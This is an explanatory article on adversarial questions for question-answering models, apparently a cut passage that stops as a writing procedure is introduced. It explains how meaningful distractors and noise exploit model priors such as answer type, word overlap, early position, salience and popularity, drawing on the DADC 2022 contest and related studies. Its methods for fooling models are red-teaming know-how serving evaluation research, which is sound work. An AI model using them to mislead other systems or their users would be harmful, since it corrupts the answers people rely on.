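# Distractors and noise in adversarial questions for language models

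## What is a distractor-based adversarial question?

An adversarial question is one that people can answer but that leads a language model to a wrong answer. Researchers write such questions to find out whether a model with high test scores has understood a text or has only learned a shortcut that usually works. They can build one by adding a meaningful distractor or noise, neither of which changes the correct answer. A meaningful distractor relates to the question and points to a particular wrong answer. Noise makes the question or the text around it harder to process, without pointing to any particular answer.

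A short invented passage shows the difference:

> Mara Lindqvist grew up in Bergen and joined a touring theatre company at nineteen. In 1987 Lindqvist starred in *The Salt Road* as a lighthouse keeper's widow, opposite Henrik Dahl, and won a national prize for the part. Tomas Varga directed the film. Lindqvist then left the screen and spent eleven years on the stage in Oslo.

Here is one question about it, first plain, then with a meaningful distractor, then with noise:

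- Who directed the film?
- Mara Lindqvist won a national prize for playing a lighthouse keeper's widow in the film. Who directed it?
- A cinema with 240 seats showed the film on a wet Thursday, starting twenty minutes late. Who directed it?

The correct answer is Tomas Varga every time. The sentence about the prize is true but irrelevant to who directed the film, and it puts Lindqvist's name next to a "who" question. The sentence about the cinema is also irrelevant but names nobody, so a model distracted by it could give any wrong answer.

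The task here is extractive question answering, in which the model answers by marking a span of words in a given passage. It can't make up a director. If it answers wrongly, it will probably mark another person's name, because "who" determines the answer type, meaning the kind of thing the question asks for (a person here, a place or a number in other questions). Lindqvist and Dahl are both competing candidates, which are wrong answers of the right type that appear in the passage.

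Lindqvist is far more salient, or prominent, in the passage than Varga. Her name comes first and appears three times, and the whole passage is about her, while Varga gets one short sentence. A model may well have a prior in favour of salient names, meaning that it tends to favour them before it has worked out what the question asks. Most questions that people would naturally ask about this passage concern Lindqvist, so the prior usually helps, but it hurts when the answer is the director.

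The example of the actor and the director comes from *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), which describes how a University of Texas team placed first in a contest to fool a question-answering model. The team noticed that distractors seemed to work best when the correct answer was not the most salient entity of its type, and gave the example of a director mentioned briefly in a passage mostly about one actor. They called this observation anecdotal, and the model they tested is now outdated.

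Contests of this kind use the model error rate as the score, which is the share of submitted adversarial questions that the model answers wrongly. If someone submits the three questions above and the model gets only the one with Lindqvist's prize wrong, the rate is one in three. The rate reflects the writers' skill as much as the model's weakness, because the writers choose which questions to submit.

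### Telling a distractor from noise

According to Kovatchev and colleagues, meaningful distractors and noise both add information to the question and make use of the model's priors. Meaningful distractors direct the model towards a wrong answer, while noise relies on making the question more complex. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the question's writer could have predicted the model's wrong answer. That answer is "Mara Lindqvist" for the prize question, while the cinema question has no predictable wrong answer.

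A model's wrong answers can show whether the distractor misled it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs and examined the questions that models had answered correctly before the addition but wrongly after it. In 96.6% of those failures, the model had picked its answer from the added sentence. People made mistakes on the altered paragraphs too, but only 27.3% of their new errors came from that sentence; the rest were mostly ordinary slips. The models tested have long been superseded, but the method can still be used to check whether a distractor worked as its author intended.

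Earlier work used "distraction" and "noise" slightly differently. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its noise tests introduced misspellings, such as "teh" for "the", and its distraction tests added trivially true statements to a sentence. One added "and false is not true", which could push models of the time toward answering "contradiction" because they tended to read a strong negation word as a sign of it. Another added "and true is true" five times, which mainly made the sentence longer. By the Texas team's definitions, the negation is a meaningful distractor and the repetition looks more like noise. One paper may therefore report as "distraction" what another reports as "noise".

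Measurements inside a model show that noise also pulls it slightly towards words related to the noise. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts different text in front of the prompt "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" contains no rival city, yet it lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, compared with 0.2 for the single word "Calculator". Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, also raised the scores of words connected with the irrelevant sentence. But a word like "computers" is not a competing candidate, because it is the wrong type of answer for a prompt that asks for a capital.

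### The question, the passage and the answer options

In the film example, the misleading material is in the question, which can happen even when there is no passage. Hu, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA from questions that a model must answer from memory. Each question combines a salient association, which suggests one answer, with a decisive constraint, which requires another. The suggested answer and the model's prior in its favour both come from training.

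Jia and Liang put the distractor in the passage. One of their passages is about quarterbacks, and the question asks who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer is John Elway. Their program AddSent, with crowdworkers correcting its grammar, added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model answered "John Elway" before the addition and "Jeff Dean" after it.

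In a multiple-choice test, the misleading material can include the answer options. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) asked which country the Iranian writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from, and offered Switzerland, Germany, Austria and France. She was Swiss, but the question came with a true hint about his second wife, who was German. The hint could lead the model to a wrong answer because Germany was one of the options. Over 1,000 questions of this kind in English and Farsi, accuracy fell by 25% on average across nine models, including GPT-4o, when the hint was present. The prompt in that comparison contained no evidence for the correct answer, so the test was partly one of memory, unlike the film question.

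The word "distractor" has a different meaning in multiple-choice tests, where designers use it for any wrong option. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for wrong options, but only those that nothing in the context supports. It calls the wrong option that the misleading context supports "the lure", which corresponds to the wrong answer that a meaningful distractor points to.

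An author can insert distracting material, as Jia and Liang did by adding a sentence, or use what is already there. Entrants in the Texas team's contest received finished passages and could write only the question, so they had to find a plausible wrong answer in the text and word the question to suggest it. One of their passages describes discs of debris around stars, which include wide belts with radii of over 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and narrow belts with radii of 20 to 30 AU "and relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how one would classify a belt with a radius between 80 and 90 AU and relatively sharp boundaries. Its radius makes it a wide belt, but the question repeated the phrase about boundaries from the description of narrow belts, and the model answered "narrow belts".

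Inserting a distractor makes its effect easier to measure, because the same question exists with and without it. If the answer changes, that is good evidence that the distractor caused the change. A question that exploits its passage allows this comparison only if the author also writes a plain version, such as "Who directed the film?" above. Without a plain version, it's hard to tell whether the borrowed phrase about sharp boundaries misled the model or the model simply couldn't compare 80 with 50.

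### Where the correct answer stops being the same

The correct answer must still be correct after the distractor is added. The contest rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) required the passage to contain exactly one valid answer, and counted an example as valid only if the model got it wrong and a sufficiently well-trained person got it right. A good distractor can come close to breaking these rules. In the debris question, the passage associates sharp boundaries with narrow belts, so even a careful reader might hesitate before answering based on the radius.

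Jia and Liang required that an added sentence not contradict the correct answer. They read 100 of one model's failures and found only one added sentence that someone could take for an answer to the question. They also gave the altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, whose score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was picked at random from those that human checkers had approved. Later work includes the same condition in the instructions for a text generator. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a language model to write a hard negative, which in that paper means a long distracting document that fits the problem's topic and style but has no bearing on its answer. The prompt requires that the original answer stay exactly the same.

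A question with a false premise breaks this condition. "Which prize did Tomas Varga win for directing *The Salt Road*?" may lead a model to answer "a national prize", but the passage mentions no prize for Varga, and the right reply is to say so. Such a question tests whether a model will challenge its user. A context that asserts a false answer breaks the condition in a different way. If the sentence "Mara Lindqvist directed *The Salt Road*" were added to the passage, the text would contradict itself, and what the model should do would depend on which sentence it has reason to trust. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) tests this second case, under the name "adversarial factuality", with prompts that confidently state a false claim and then ask the original question.

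The best evidence that the line matters comes from *MisleadQA*, which puts both kinds of context on the same questions. Suppose the question is about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. An out-of-scope context gives the true figure for 2016. A false context gives the 2016 figure as if it were the one for 2015. Both point to the same wrong option. Wang and colleagues ran six open-weight models on questions that each model could already answer unaided:

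| Context in the prompt | Share of answers that switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| True but out of scope, alone | 29.3% |
| False, alone | 75.4% |
| True but out of scope, with the correct evidence | 0.9% |
| False, with the correct evidence | 21.0% |

With the false statement placed before the correct evidence, that last figure rose to 38.1%; with the correct evidence first, it was 3.9%.

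Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps show why these are different tests. They told the models to answer only from context that applied to the question, and to abstain if that context was missing or conflicting. Under that instruction, a model should still answer correctly when it sees the out-of-scope figure with the correct evidence. It should give the wrong answer when it sees only the false figure, because that is the only applicable context, and abstain when it sees the false figure with the correct evidence. A model that picks the wrong option after reading a false statement may therefore be following its instructions. But if a passage credits a film to Varga, no sensible instruction makes "Mara Lindqvist" the correct answer to who directed it.

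The 0.9% comes from easy conditions, so it doesn't show that true distractors have become harmless. Each context in *MisleadQA* is a single claim that states its year, place or entity outright, and the figure covers only questions that the model got right both unaided and with the correct evidence alone. The models were also fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters), and the Qwen models among them ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

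### Oversensitivity and overstability

Oversensitivity means that a harmless change to a model's input alters its answer, and overstability means that the model misses a change that matters. Jia and Liang contrasted their reading models, which were overstable, with image classifiers, which may relabel a picture after a change to its pixels that no person can see. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but report different events, and the reading models treated them as if they were the same.

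Noise mostly tests for oversensitivity, since a detail like the wet Thursday should not change the model's answer. Meaningful distractors mostly exploit overstability. The two are easy to confuse because a successful distractor also changes an answer that should have stayed the same, as in the switch from Elway to Dean. Jia and Liang were diagnosing the cause of that switch, which was that the model could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

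Changing the question is a direct test for overstability. "Who directed the film?" and "Who won a prize for the film?" have different answers, and a model that replies "Mara Lindqvist" to both has ignored the words that distinguish them. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, which uses "undersensitivity" for the same failing. They searched for changes to a question's meaning that left the model's answer the same but made it more confident. For dialogue systems, Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, divided their tests into "Should-Not-Change" edits, which preserve the meaning, and "Should-Change" edits, which subtly alter it.

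A single system can be both overstable and oversensitive, so the two failings are not opposite ends of a scale. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found both in essay-scoring programs. On the oversensitive side, adding as few as three tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough to raise or lower the scores of about 99% of the essays.

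## Which priors mislead a model, and why does the prominence of the correct answer matter?

A meaningful distractor misleads a model more easily when it points to an answer the model already tends to favour. Models that answer questions about a passage tend to favour answers that are of the expected type, appear near words from the question, come early in the passage, or name its main subject. Models that answer from memory also tend to favour answers that were frequent in their training data. Training produces these priors because they usually lead to the correct answer, so writers of adversarial questions look for cases where they don't.

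### The expected type of answer

The Texas team explored the contest model's priors by asking it questions unrelated to the passage. One passage was about Stephen Austin, a colonizer of Texas. When the team asked who won the Golden Globe for Best Actor in 1997, the model confidently answered "Stephen Austin". According to Kovatchev and colleagues, the model was very good at identifying the kind of answer a question called for, such as a name for "who" or a quantity for "how many", and would return an answer of that kind whatever the question was about.

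Choosing an answer from the question word alone is a good strategy in a short passage, because that word rules out almost every candidate. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passage about a hack of Sony Pictures and the question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, so a system can find the answer from the word "When".

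To see how often this happens, Sugawara and colleagues gave a reading model only the first few words of questions from SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the accepted answer and has a maximum of 100. The model scored 77.2 with whole questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. The answer type alone was therefore enough to answer only a minority of SQuAD questions.

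Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran a similar test on other data with BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On questions that people had typed into Google, BERT scored 50.3 from the first word alone, compared with 73.5 from the full question. They also wrote a program that only returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and the first location for "where". On four of their five datasets, it reached more than 40% of BERT's score.

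This prior can mislead the model when the passage contains another candidate of the right type. If the passage named only one person, the Texas team had little chance of misleading the model this way on a "who" question, so they reworded the question to make it harder for the model to rely on its shortcuts.

The Golden Globe probe is a single example, and its passage contained no answer, so it doesn't show that the model would ignore an answer that was present. Austin was both a person and the subject of the passage, so his prominence may have contributed to the result.

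*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a systematic way to make nonsense questions, which is to delete the least important words from a question one at a time for as long as the model's answer stays exactly the same. What remains is often meaningless to a person, yet on SQuAD the model's confidence fell only slightly. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) gives an example in which the question shrank to the single word "news". The model still gave the correct answer, "Classic", and its confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.51. "News" doesn't specify an answer type the way "who" does, so the model probably relied on something else, such as where related words occur in the passage.

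### Words shared with the question

The Texas team's other nonsense probe used a passage about a computer game that the BBC revived on its Radio 4 website "for the initial broadcast of the Tertiary Phase". The team's question began with "Tweedledum and Tweedledee", copied most of that sentence, and replaced "of the Tertiary Phase" with "Tweedledee and Tweedledum?". The model answered "the Tertiary Phase". The team concluded that, when unsure, the model looked for the part of the passage most similar to the question and returned the words next to it.

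They called this a bias towards semantic similarity, but word overlap is enough to explain it, since the question copied the passage almost word for word. A person who had to give some answer might well have done the same, because the copied sentence breaks off exactly where "the Tertiary Phase" belongs. The probe is therefore more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence of a failing.

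Word overlap is useful because people who write questions about a passage tend to reuse its words. Sugawara and colleagues counted the words that each SQuAD question shared with each sentence of its passage, leaving out very common words. Passages averaged about five sentences, and 76.3% of the answers were in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The reading model scored 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. It scored only 45.2 on the 15.7% of questions where the answer was outside the most similar sentence and the first two words of the question did not help either.

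A year earlier, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, had combined type and overlap into one rule, which is to choose a span of the expected type that is close to important words from the question. In their example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, and the passage lists several buildings with their dates. The rule selects 1688–1692, the dates that follow the church's name, and applying it doesn't require understanding what building activity is.

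They first built a simple model around this rule. It largely ignored word order and scored 56.2 on SQuAD. They then tried a recurrent network, which processes the words in sequence. It scored 58.2 on the unmarked passage and 71.8 when they marked each passage word that also occurred in the question.

A later version of the network, called FastQA, competed with the best systems of the time. Weissenborn and colleagues read a sample of its answers and found that the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. This is probably the clearest evidence in the older work that one rule was responsible for both the correct answers and the errors. One error was on a question about which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism. The answer is Taoism, but the system chose "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism flourishing.

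The writer of an adversarial question can exploit overlap by using words from the wrong part of the passage, as the Texas team did with the "relatively sharp boundaries" of narrow debris belts. Overlap can also make a model answer when it shouldn't. Sen and Saffari tested models on questions the passage didn't answer, which the models were supposed to label as unanswerable. The more words such a question shared with the passage, the fewer models labelled it correctly.

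Sugawara and colleagues also tested their reading model on paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added a distracting sentence. When the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, removing the rest of the passage raised the model's score from 58.2 to 81.1. These questions were evidently not very hard for the model, and most of the difficulty came from the surrounding text.

All of these models are now outdated, and by 2024 shared words alone seemed to mislead newer models less. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested models of the GPT-4 generation on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They concluded that these models tended to ignore misleading word overlap but could still follow a false chain of facts, which caused a relative drop in F1 of up to 45%.

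One of their questions asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. GPT-4 answered correctly until the prompt included two invented paragraphs about a different 1983 combat game, by Atari, which also had a 2003 remake. It then named the creator of that remake. The invented paragraphs also share many words with the question, so in this example it's hard to say how much of the error came from the chain of facts and how much from the wording.

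### Early position

Writers often put the most important information first. In SQuAD, about a third of the answers are in the first sentence of the passage. A model trained on it could learn to look there first.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested what happens when the training data makes this shortcut perfect. They took the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers were in the first sentence, trained BERT on those alone, and then tested it on ordinary SQuAD questions. It scored 37.48. For comparison, they trained BERT on the same number of questions drawn at random, and it scored 85.06, so the small amount of data was not the problem. Breaking the results down by the position of the answer shows what went wrong:

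| Training data for BERT | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer elsewhere | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| First-sentence answers only, with correction for position | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| Full SQuAD training set | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |

The correction in the middle row works by giving the model the shortcut during training, so that it has less reason to learn it. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to position $i$ as the start or end of the answer, and let $b_i$ describe how common answers are at that position in the training data. Ko and colleagues trained the model on the combination

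$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + g \log b_i)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and $g$ is a weight that the model learns. Since $b_i$ already accounts for the position of the answer, $p_i$ has to account for everything else. At test time they dropped $b_i$ and used $p_i$ alone.

Cutting every training passage down to its first sentence brought the score back up to 81.18, and shuffling the passages' sentences instead brought it to 81.90. The model therefore picked up the bias only when the training passages had other sentences that it could always safely ignore.

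Kovatchev and colleagues cite this paper for their claim that the contest's model was biased towards entities that appeared first, but it supports the claim only in part. With the full training set, BERT did equally well wherever the answer was, as the last row shows. Training on answers from the second sentence biased it towards that sentence, so it had no fixed preference for beginnings and learned where the answers were. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of SQuAD test passages, BERT's score fell only from 75.6 to 70.5, and they concluded that it did not rely on position. The contest's model may still have favoured early entities, but neither result shows that ordinary training on SQuAD would have made it do so.

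If a model does have this prior, a writer can easily exploit it by asking about something near the end of the passage and making sure that a candidate of the same type comes first.

### The main subject of the passage

Early position is only one part of salience. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) finds that an entity is more likely to be central to a text if it is a grammatical subject, a person, or part of a heading. In biographies, the typical salient entity is a single named person mentioned throughout the text. In travel guides, however, places are on average more salient than people. One guide mentions the writers Amy Tan and Maya Angelou in a sentence, but its most salient entity is Oakland.

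The answer to a "who" question about that guide must be a person, so Oakland is irrelevant and what matters is which person is most salient.

The salience prior helps because people normally talk about what is central. Kovatchev and colleagues make this point about language in general, and observe that their successful questions instead asked about surprising aspects of the text. A simple program can apply such a prior by counting names. One baseline in *Quasar* (2017), a collection of question-answering datasets, returns the candidate that occurs most often in the text. A second version excludes any candidate mentioned in the question. On the passage about *The Salt Road*, the first program would answer "Lindqvist" to any "who" question. The second could not give that answer to the question that mentions the prize, because that question names her. Naming the distractor in the question may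 therefore help a model rule it out, which a writer could avoid by describing her without the name.

One of the Texas team's examples shows how hard it can be to tell salience from other causes. The passage says that the founders of Hogwarts worried about how to select students "after their deaths", and that Godric Gryffindor then took off his hat. The team asked whose death the wizards who started the school were worried about. The correct answer is the founders, but the model answered "Godric Gryffindor", which the team described as returning a salient named entity. But his name also comes directly after the word "deaths", so the overlap prior would lead to the same mistake.

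### What is frequent in training data

A model can also favour an answer because it saw that answer often during training. This usually helps, since a famous person or place is the answer to more questions than an obscure one. It hurts when the correct answer is the obscure one, and TrapQA's questions are built to exploit this.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers models gave when asked, with no passage to read, for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by how many language versions of Wikipedia cover a person or place. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older ChatGPT model, between about 40% and 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the dataset. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared together with the subject of the question in more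 Wikipedia articles than the correct answer did. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model might name a better-known director instead of the right one, or the film's producer.

Their own figures for films don't fit the first suggestion very well. These are the median popularity counts for the questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
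| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a basketball player | 75 | 186 |

When the model named the wrong director, that director was typically less well known than the right one. The bias toward popular answers was strongest for birthplaces, where the model had the least knowledge and kept repeating the same cities. Only 13% of its wrong birthplace answers were distinct.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for a related problem, in which one condition in a question causes a model to overlook another. In the standard example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" overshadowed "singer".

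In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, put this in mathematical form. Suppose that the training data contains two groups of statements that share most of their wording. In the common group, a distinguishing phrase $x_a$ leads to the answer $Y_a$, and in the rare group a different phrase $x_b$ leads to $Y_b$. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains $x_b$ but the model still gives $Y_a$. They measured this with a relative rate:

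$$R = \frac{\text{how often the model gives } Y_a \text{ when the prompt contains } x_b}{\text{how often it gives } Y_a \text{ when the prompt contains } x_a}$$

They then trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, so that they could control exactly how much more common one group was. If there are $P$ common statements for every rare one, the rate followed

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

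where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each doubling of $P$ thus raises the rate by the same amount, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100.

The rate rose in the same way as the whole prompt got longer relative to its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" sets the rare case apart, so the ratio is seven to one by the paper's count. This fits the experience of people who write adversarial questions, since "Who directed the film?" and "Who starred in the film?" also differ by a single word. But the experiments tested facts that models learned in training, so it's a guess that the same relationship holds for questions about a passage.

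### Why a less prominent answer is easier to displace

The Texas team observed that distractors work best when the correct answer is less salient. A simple model of how priors work predicts this. Suppose a system scores each candidate on how well it matches the question, adds a bonus for salience, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Weissenborn and colleagues' simple model added up scores in this way, using one for type and one for nearby question words, but it had no score for salience.

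In the film passage, with invented numbers, Lindqvist has a salience bonus of 2 and Varga has none. For the question "Who directed the film?", Varga has a match score of 5 and Lindqvist has 2, so Varga wins with a total of 5 to 4. A distractor that raises Lindqvist's match score by 2, such as the clause about her prize, brings her total to 6, and the system gets the question wrong.

If the question is instead "Who played the lighthouse keeper's widow?", the correct answer is Lindqvist, who scores 7 from a match of 5 and her bonus of 2. Varga has a match of 2 and no bonus, so a distractor that adds 2 to his score raises it only to 4. It would have to add more than 5 to put him ahead. A distractor strong enough to displace a less prominent correct answer can therefore be too weak to displace a prominent one.

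The calculation also shows a problem with the team's observation. If Lindqvist's bonus were 4, the system would get "Who directed the film?" wrong even without a distractor. A high error rate on questions about minor figures could therefore mean that distractors work better on those questions, or only that the questions are harder even without distractors. Minor figures also tend to get a single short mention, which leaves fewer words for the question to match.

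The observation is anecdotal, because Kovatchev and colleagues did not measure the effect. They were trying to win a contest, so they combined distractors with other strategies and skipped passages that looked unpromising, including some about very well-known entities. They also mentioned a second condition, the number of other candidates in the passage, and a passage with many minor characters will often meet both conditions.

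A fair test would need questions about both prominent and minor entities from the same passages, each with and without a distractor. Adding the distractor should cause more new errors on questions about minor entities. The test could measure prominence with the method from *GUM-SAGE* (2025), which assigns each entity a graded score by checking which of several summaries of the text mention it.

### What newer experiments support

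In the most carefully controlled of the recent experiments on these priors, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, 2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare two things, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked each model for the relevant figures, such as the length of each river. The models' choices often contradicted their own figures, and they would have answered more questions correctly by following the figures.

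To find out which cues influenced the model's choices, Lehmann and colleagues selected comparisons in which each cue pointed to the correct answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then divided the model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the correct answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference. For popularity, measured by page views, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. At a ratio of 1.25, a model that is right 50% of the time when the less popular option is correct would be right 62.5% of the time when the more popular one is.

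The order of the two options mattered more than popularity in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The figure for order ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether a model favoured the first option or the second.

These results support the general idea behind the Texas team's remark, since a model can give a prominent wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to reject it. But prominence here means fame, which can differ from salience in a passage, and these models had no passage to read. Everyone in the passage about *The Salt Road* is fictional, so only salience in the passage can play a role. If the film's director were Steven Spielberg and the actress remained unknown, fame would favour the correct answer while salience in the passage favoured the wrong one. The studies by Ni and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation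 as evidence for the remark, since both concern how often something appeared in a model's training data.

Other recent work deals with salience in a text but not with answering questions. *GUM-SAGE* reports that models trying to predict a document's salient entities tend to pick common entities and those that appear early. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what models keep when they summarise documents such as reports of clinical trials. Even ten-word summaries tended to include the focus of the study and the condition being treated, while the study design mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Language models evidently rank information by importance, but summaries can't show whether that ranking also influences which name they give in answer to a question.

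The experiments also disagree about whether larger models are less vulnerable. In Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their own figures when those figures were more reliable, but the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did not. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite trend for overshadowing, which increased with size in models of up to 13 billion parameters. One possible reason is that Lehmann and colleagues tested whether a model uses a fact it can state when asked directly, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model retains a rare fact alongside a common one that resembles it. A question about a passage is closer to the first situation, because the passage contains the correct answer.

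## How do people write questions with a misleading candidate?

People write these questions by finding a wrong answer that the model already tends to favour, then wording the question so that this answer seems to fit. Seeing the model's responses helps, and people could do this in both a 2022 contest and an earlier study with trivia writers. The models they attacked are long out of date, and so are the error rates, but the writing methods are still useful.

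### The contest of 2022

The Texas team competed in Task 1 of a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people write examples meant to fool a live model. The task was extractive question answering, and each team submitted 100 questions through Dynabench, an online platform that ran the model on them.

The rules of the DADC Workshop let teams practise without limit against the model they would face in the contest, which made it worthwhile to study the model's priors with nonsense questions like the one about the Golden Globe. The organisers supplied new passages for the official round. Teams could not rehearse on those passages or withdraw a submitted question, so every question that failed to fool the model lowered their score. Questions that fooled the model on the same passage also had to have different answers, which stopped teams from repeatedly exploiting one weak spot.

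An expert validator then checked the questions, and the team with the highest validated error rate won. The 62% that Kovatchev and colleagues reported is the rate before this check, and their abstract in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* describes their first place as "pending validation". The organisers planned to announce the results at the workshop on 14 July, but the programme on the DADC Workshop (2022) website gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published a validated rate.

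A rival team, Fireworks, did somewhat worse. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) reported that 45 of their 100 questions fooled the model before verification, and that the automatic scoring had missed another 10. If those 10 count, the gap between the teams is seven points, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 questions per team.

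Both rates are high for this model. According to Romero Diaz and colleagues, it was published in 2021, and its developers trained it partly on machine-written adversarial questions. In the developers' tests, crowdworkers fooled it only 8.8% of the time after validation. The contest teams had more practice and a stronger incentive to win, and their figures had not yet been validated, so we can learn little about the model itself from the comparison.

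### How the scoring missed wrong answers

The 10 missed questions came from a flaw in how the platform checked whether a question had fooled the model. Romero described the flaw in *Task 1 false positives* (2022), a message to the organisers. In one example, a passage said that a film producer was working on a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model was asked what he was working on and answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which the platform accepted as correct.

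Max Bartolo, one of the organisers, explained that the platform compared the two answers by F1 and counted the model as fooled only if the score was below a threshold. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are in the accepted answer, with recall $R$, the share of the accepted answer's words that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The accepted answer was "a sequel to 'Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy'". SQuAD's scoring ignores articles and punctuation, so this counts as six words. The model gave only the last four, which name the old film instead of the new one, but it still scored $F_1 = 0.8$, with $P = 1$ and $R = 4/6$.

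Romero's other example was about the opening hours of a walkway. The accepted answer was "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST" (daylight saving time), and the model answered "5:00 am to 3:30 pm". By the same calculation, $P = 4/5$ and $R = 4/10$, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.53. The platform accepted this answer too.

The scoring therefore shared a weakness with the reading models, which was to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. This matters especially for questions with distractors, because a competing candidate often resembles the correct answer. If a writer marks "wide belts" as the answer to the question about debris belts, the wrong answer "narrow belts" gets an $F_1$ of 0.5. If the writer marks only "wide", it gets 0. The contest required the shortest span that answered the question, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bartolo asked teams to flag any wrong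 answers that the platform had accepted so the validator could look at them.

### Two questions that borrow from the wrong place

The question about debris belts, which comes from a passage on the Kuiper belt (the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune), combines features of the two kinds of belt in the passage:

| | Radius | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wide belts | Over 50 AU | Not described |
| Narrow belts | 20 to 30 AU | Relatively sharp |
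| Belt in the question | 80 to 90 AU | Relatively sharp |

The radius makes the belt wide, but neither 80 nor 90 appears in the passage, so a model that matches words between the question and the passage can't use the radius. The answer type doesn't help either, because "wide" and "narrow" both classify belts. The clearest remaining link between the question and the passage is the borrowed phrase about boundaries, which leads to the model's answer, "narrow belts".

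Another of the team's questions, about the Nashville country music show the Grand Ole Opry, uses a date in a similar way. The show moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on 13 June 1936. The question asks where it was on 13 June 1935. Nothing happened to the show that day, so the reader has to work out that it was still at the Hillsboro Theatre. A model that looks for the most similar date will find 13 June 1936, next to the Dixie Tabernacle.

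The first question can still be answered without the phrase about sharp boundaries, but the date in the Opry question can't be left out because it is both the distractor and the information a reader needs. To find out whether the date misled the model, a writer would have to replace it with one that doesn't resemble the date of either move, such as 2 March 1935. If the model then answered correctly, the resemblance probably caused the original error. If it still chose the Dixie Tabernacle, it may have been unable to reason about the time between two moves.

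### A procedure for writing them

Kovatchev and colleagues argue for a systematic, linguistically informed approach to writing adversarial questions. Their examples and remarks suggest a procedure that someone else could follow. Here it is, applied to the passage about Mara Lindqvist and *The Salt Road*:

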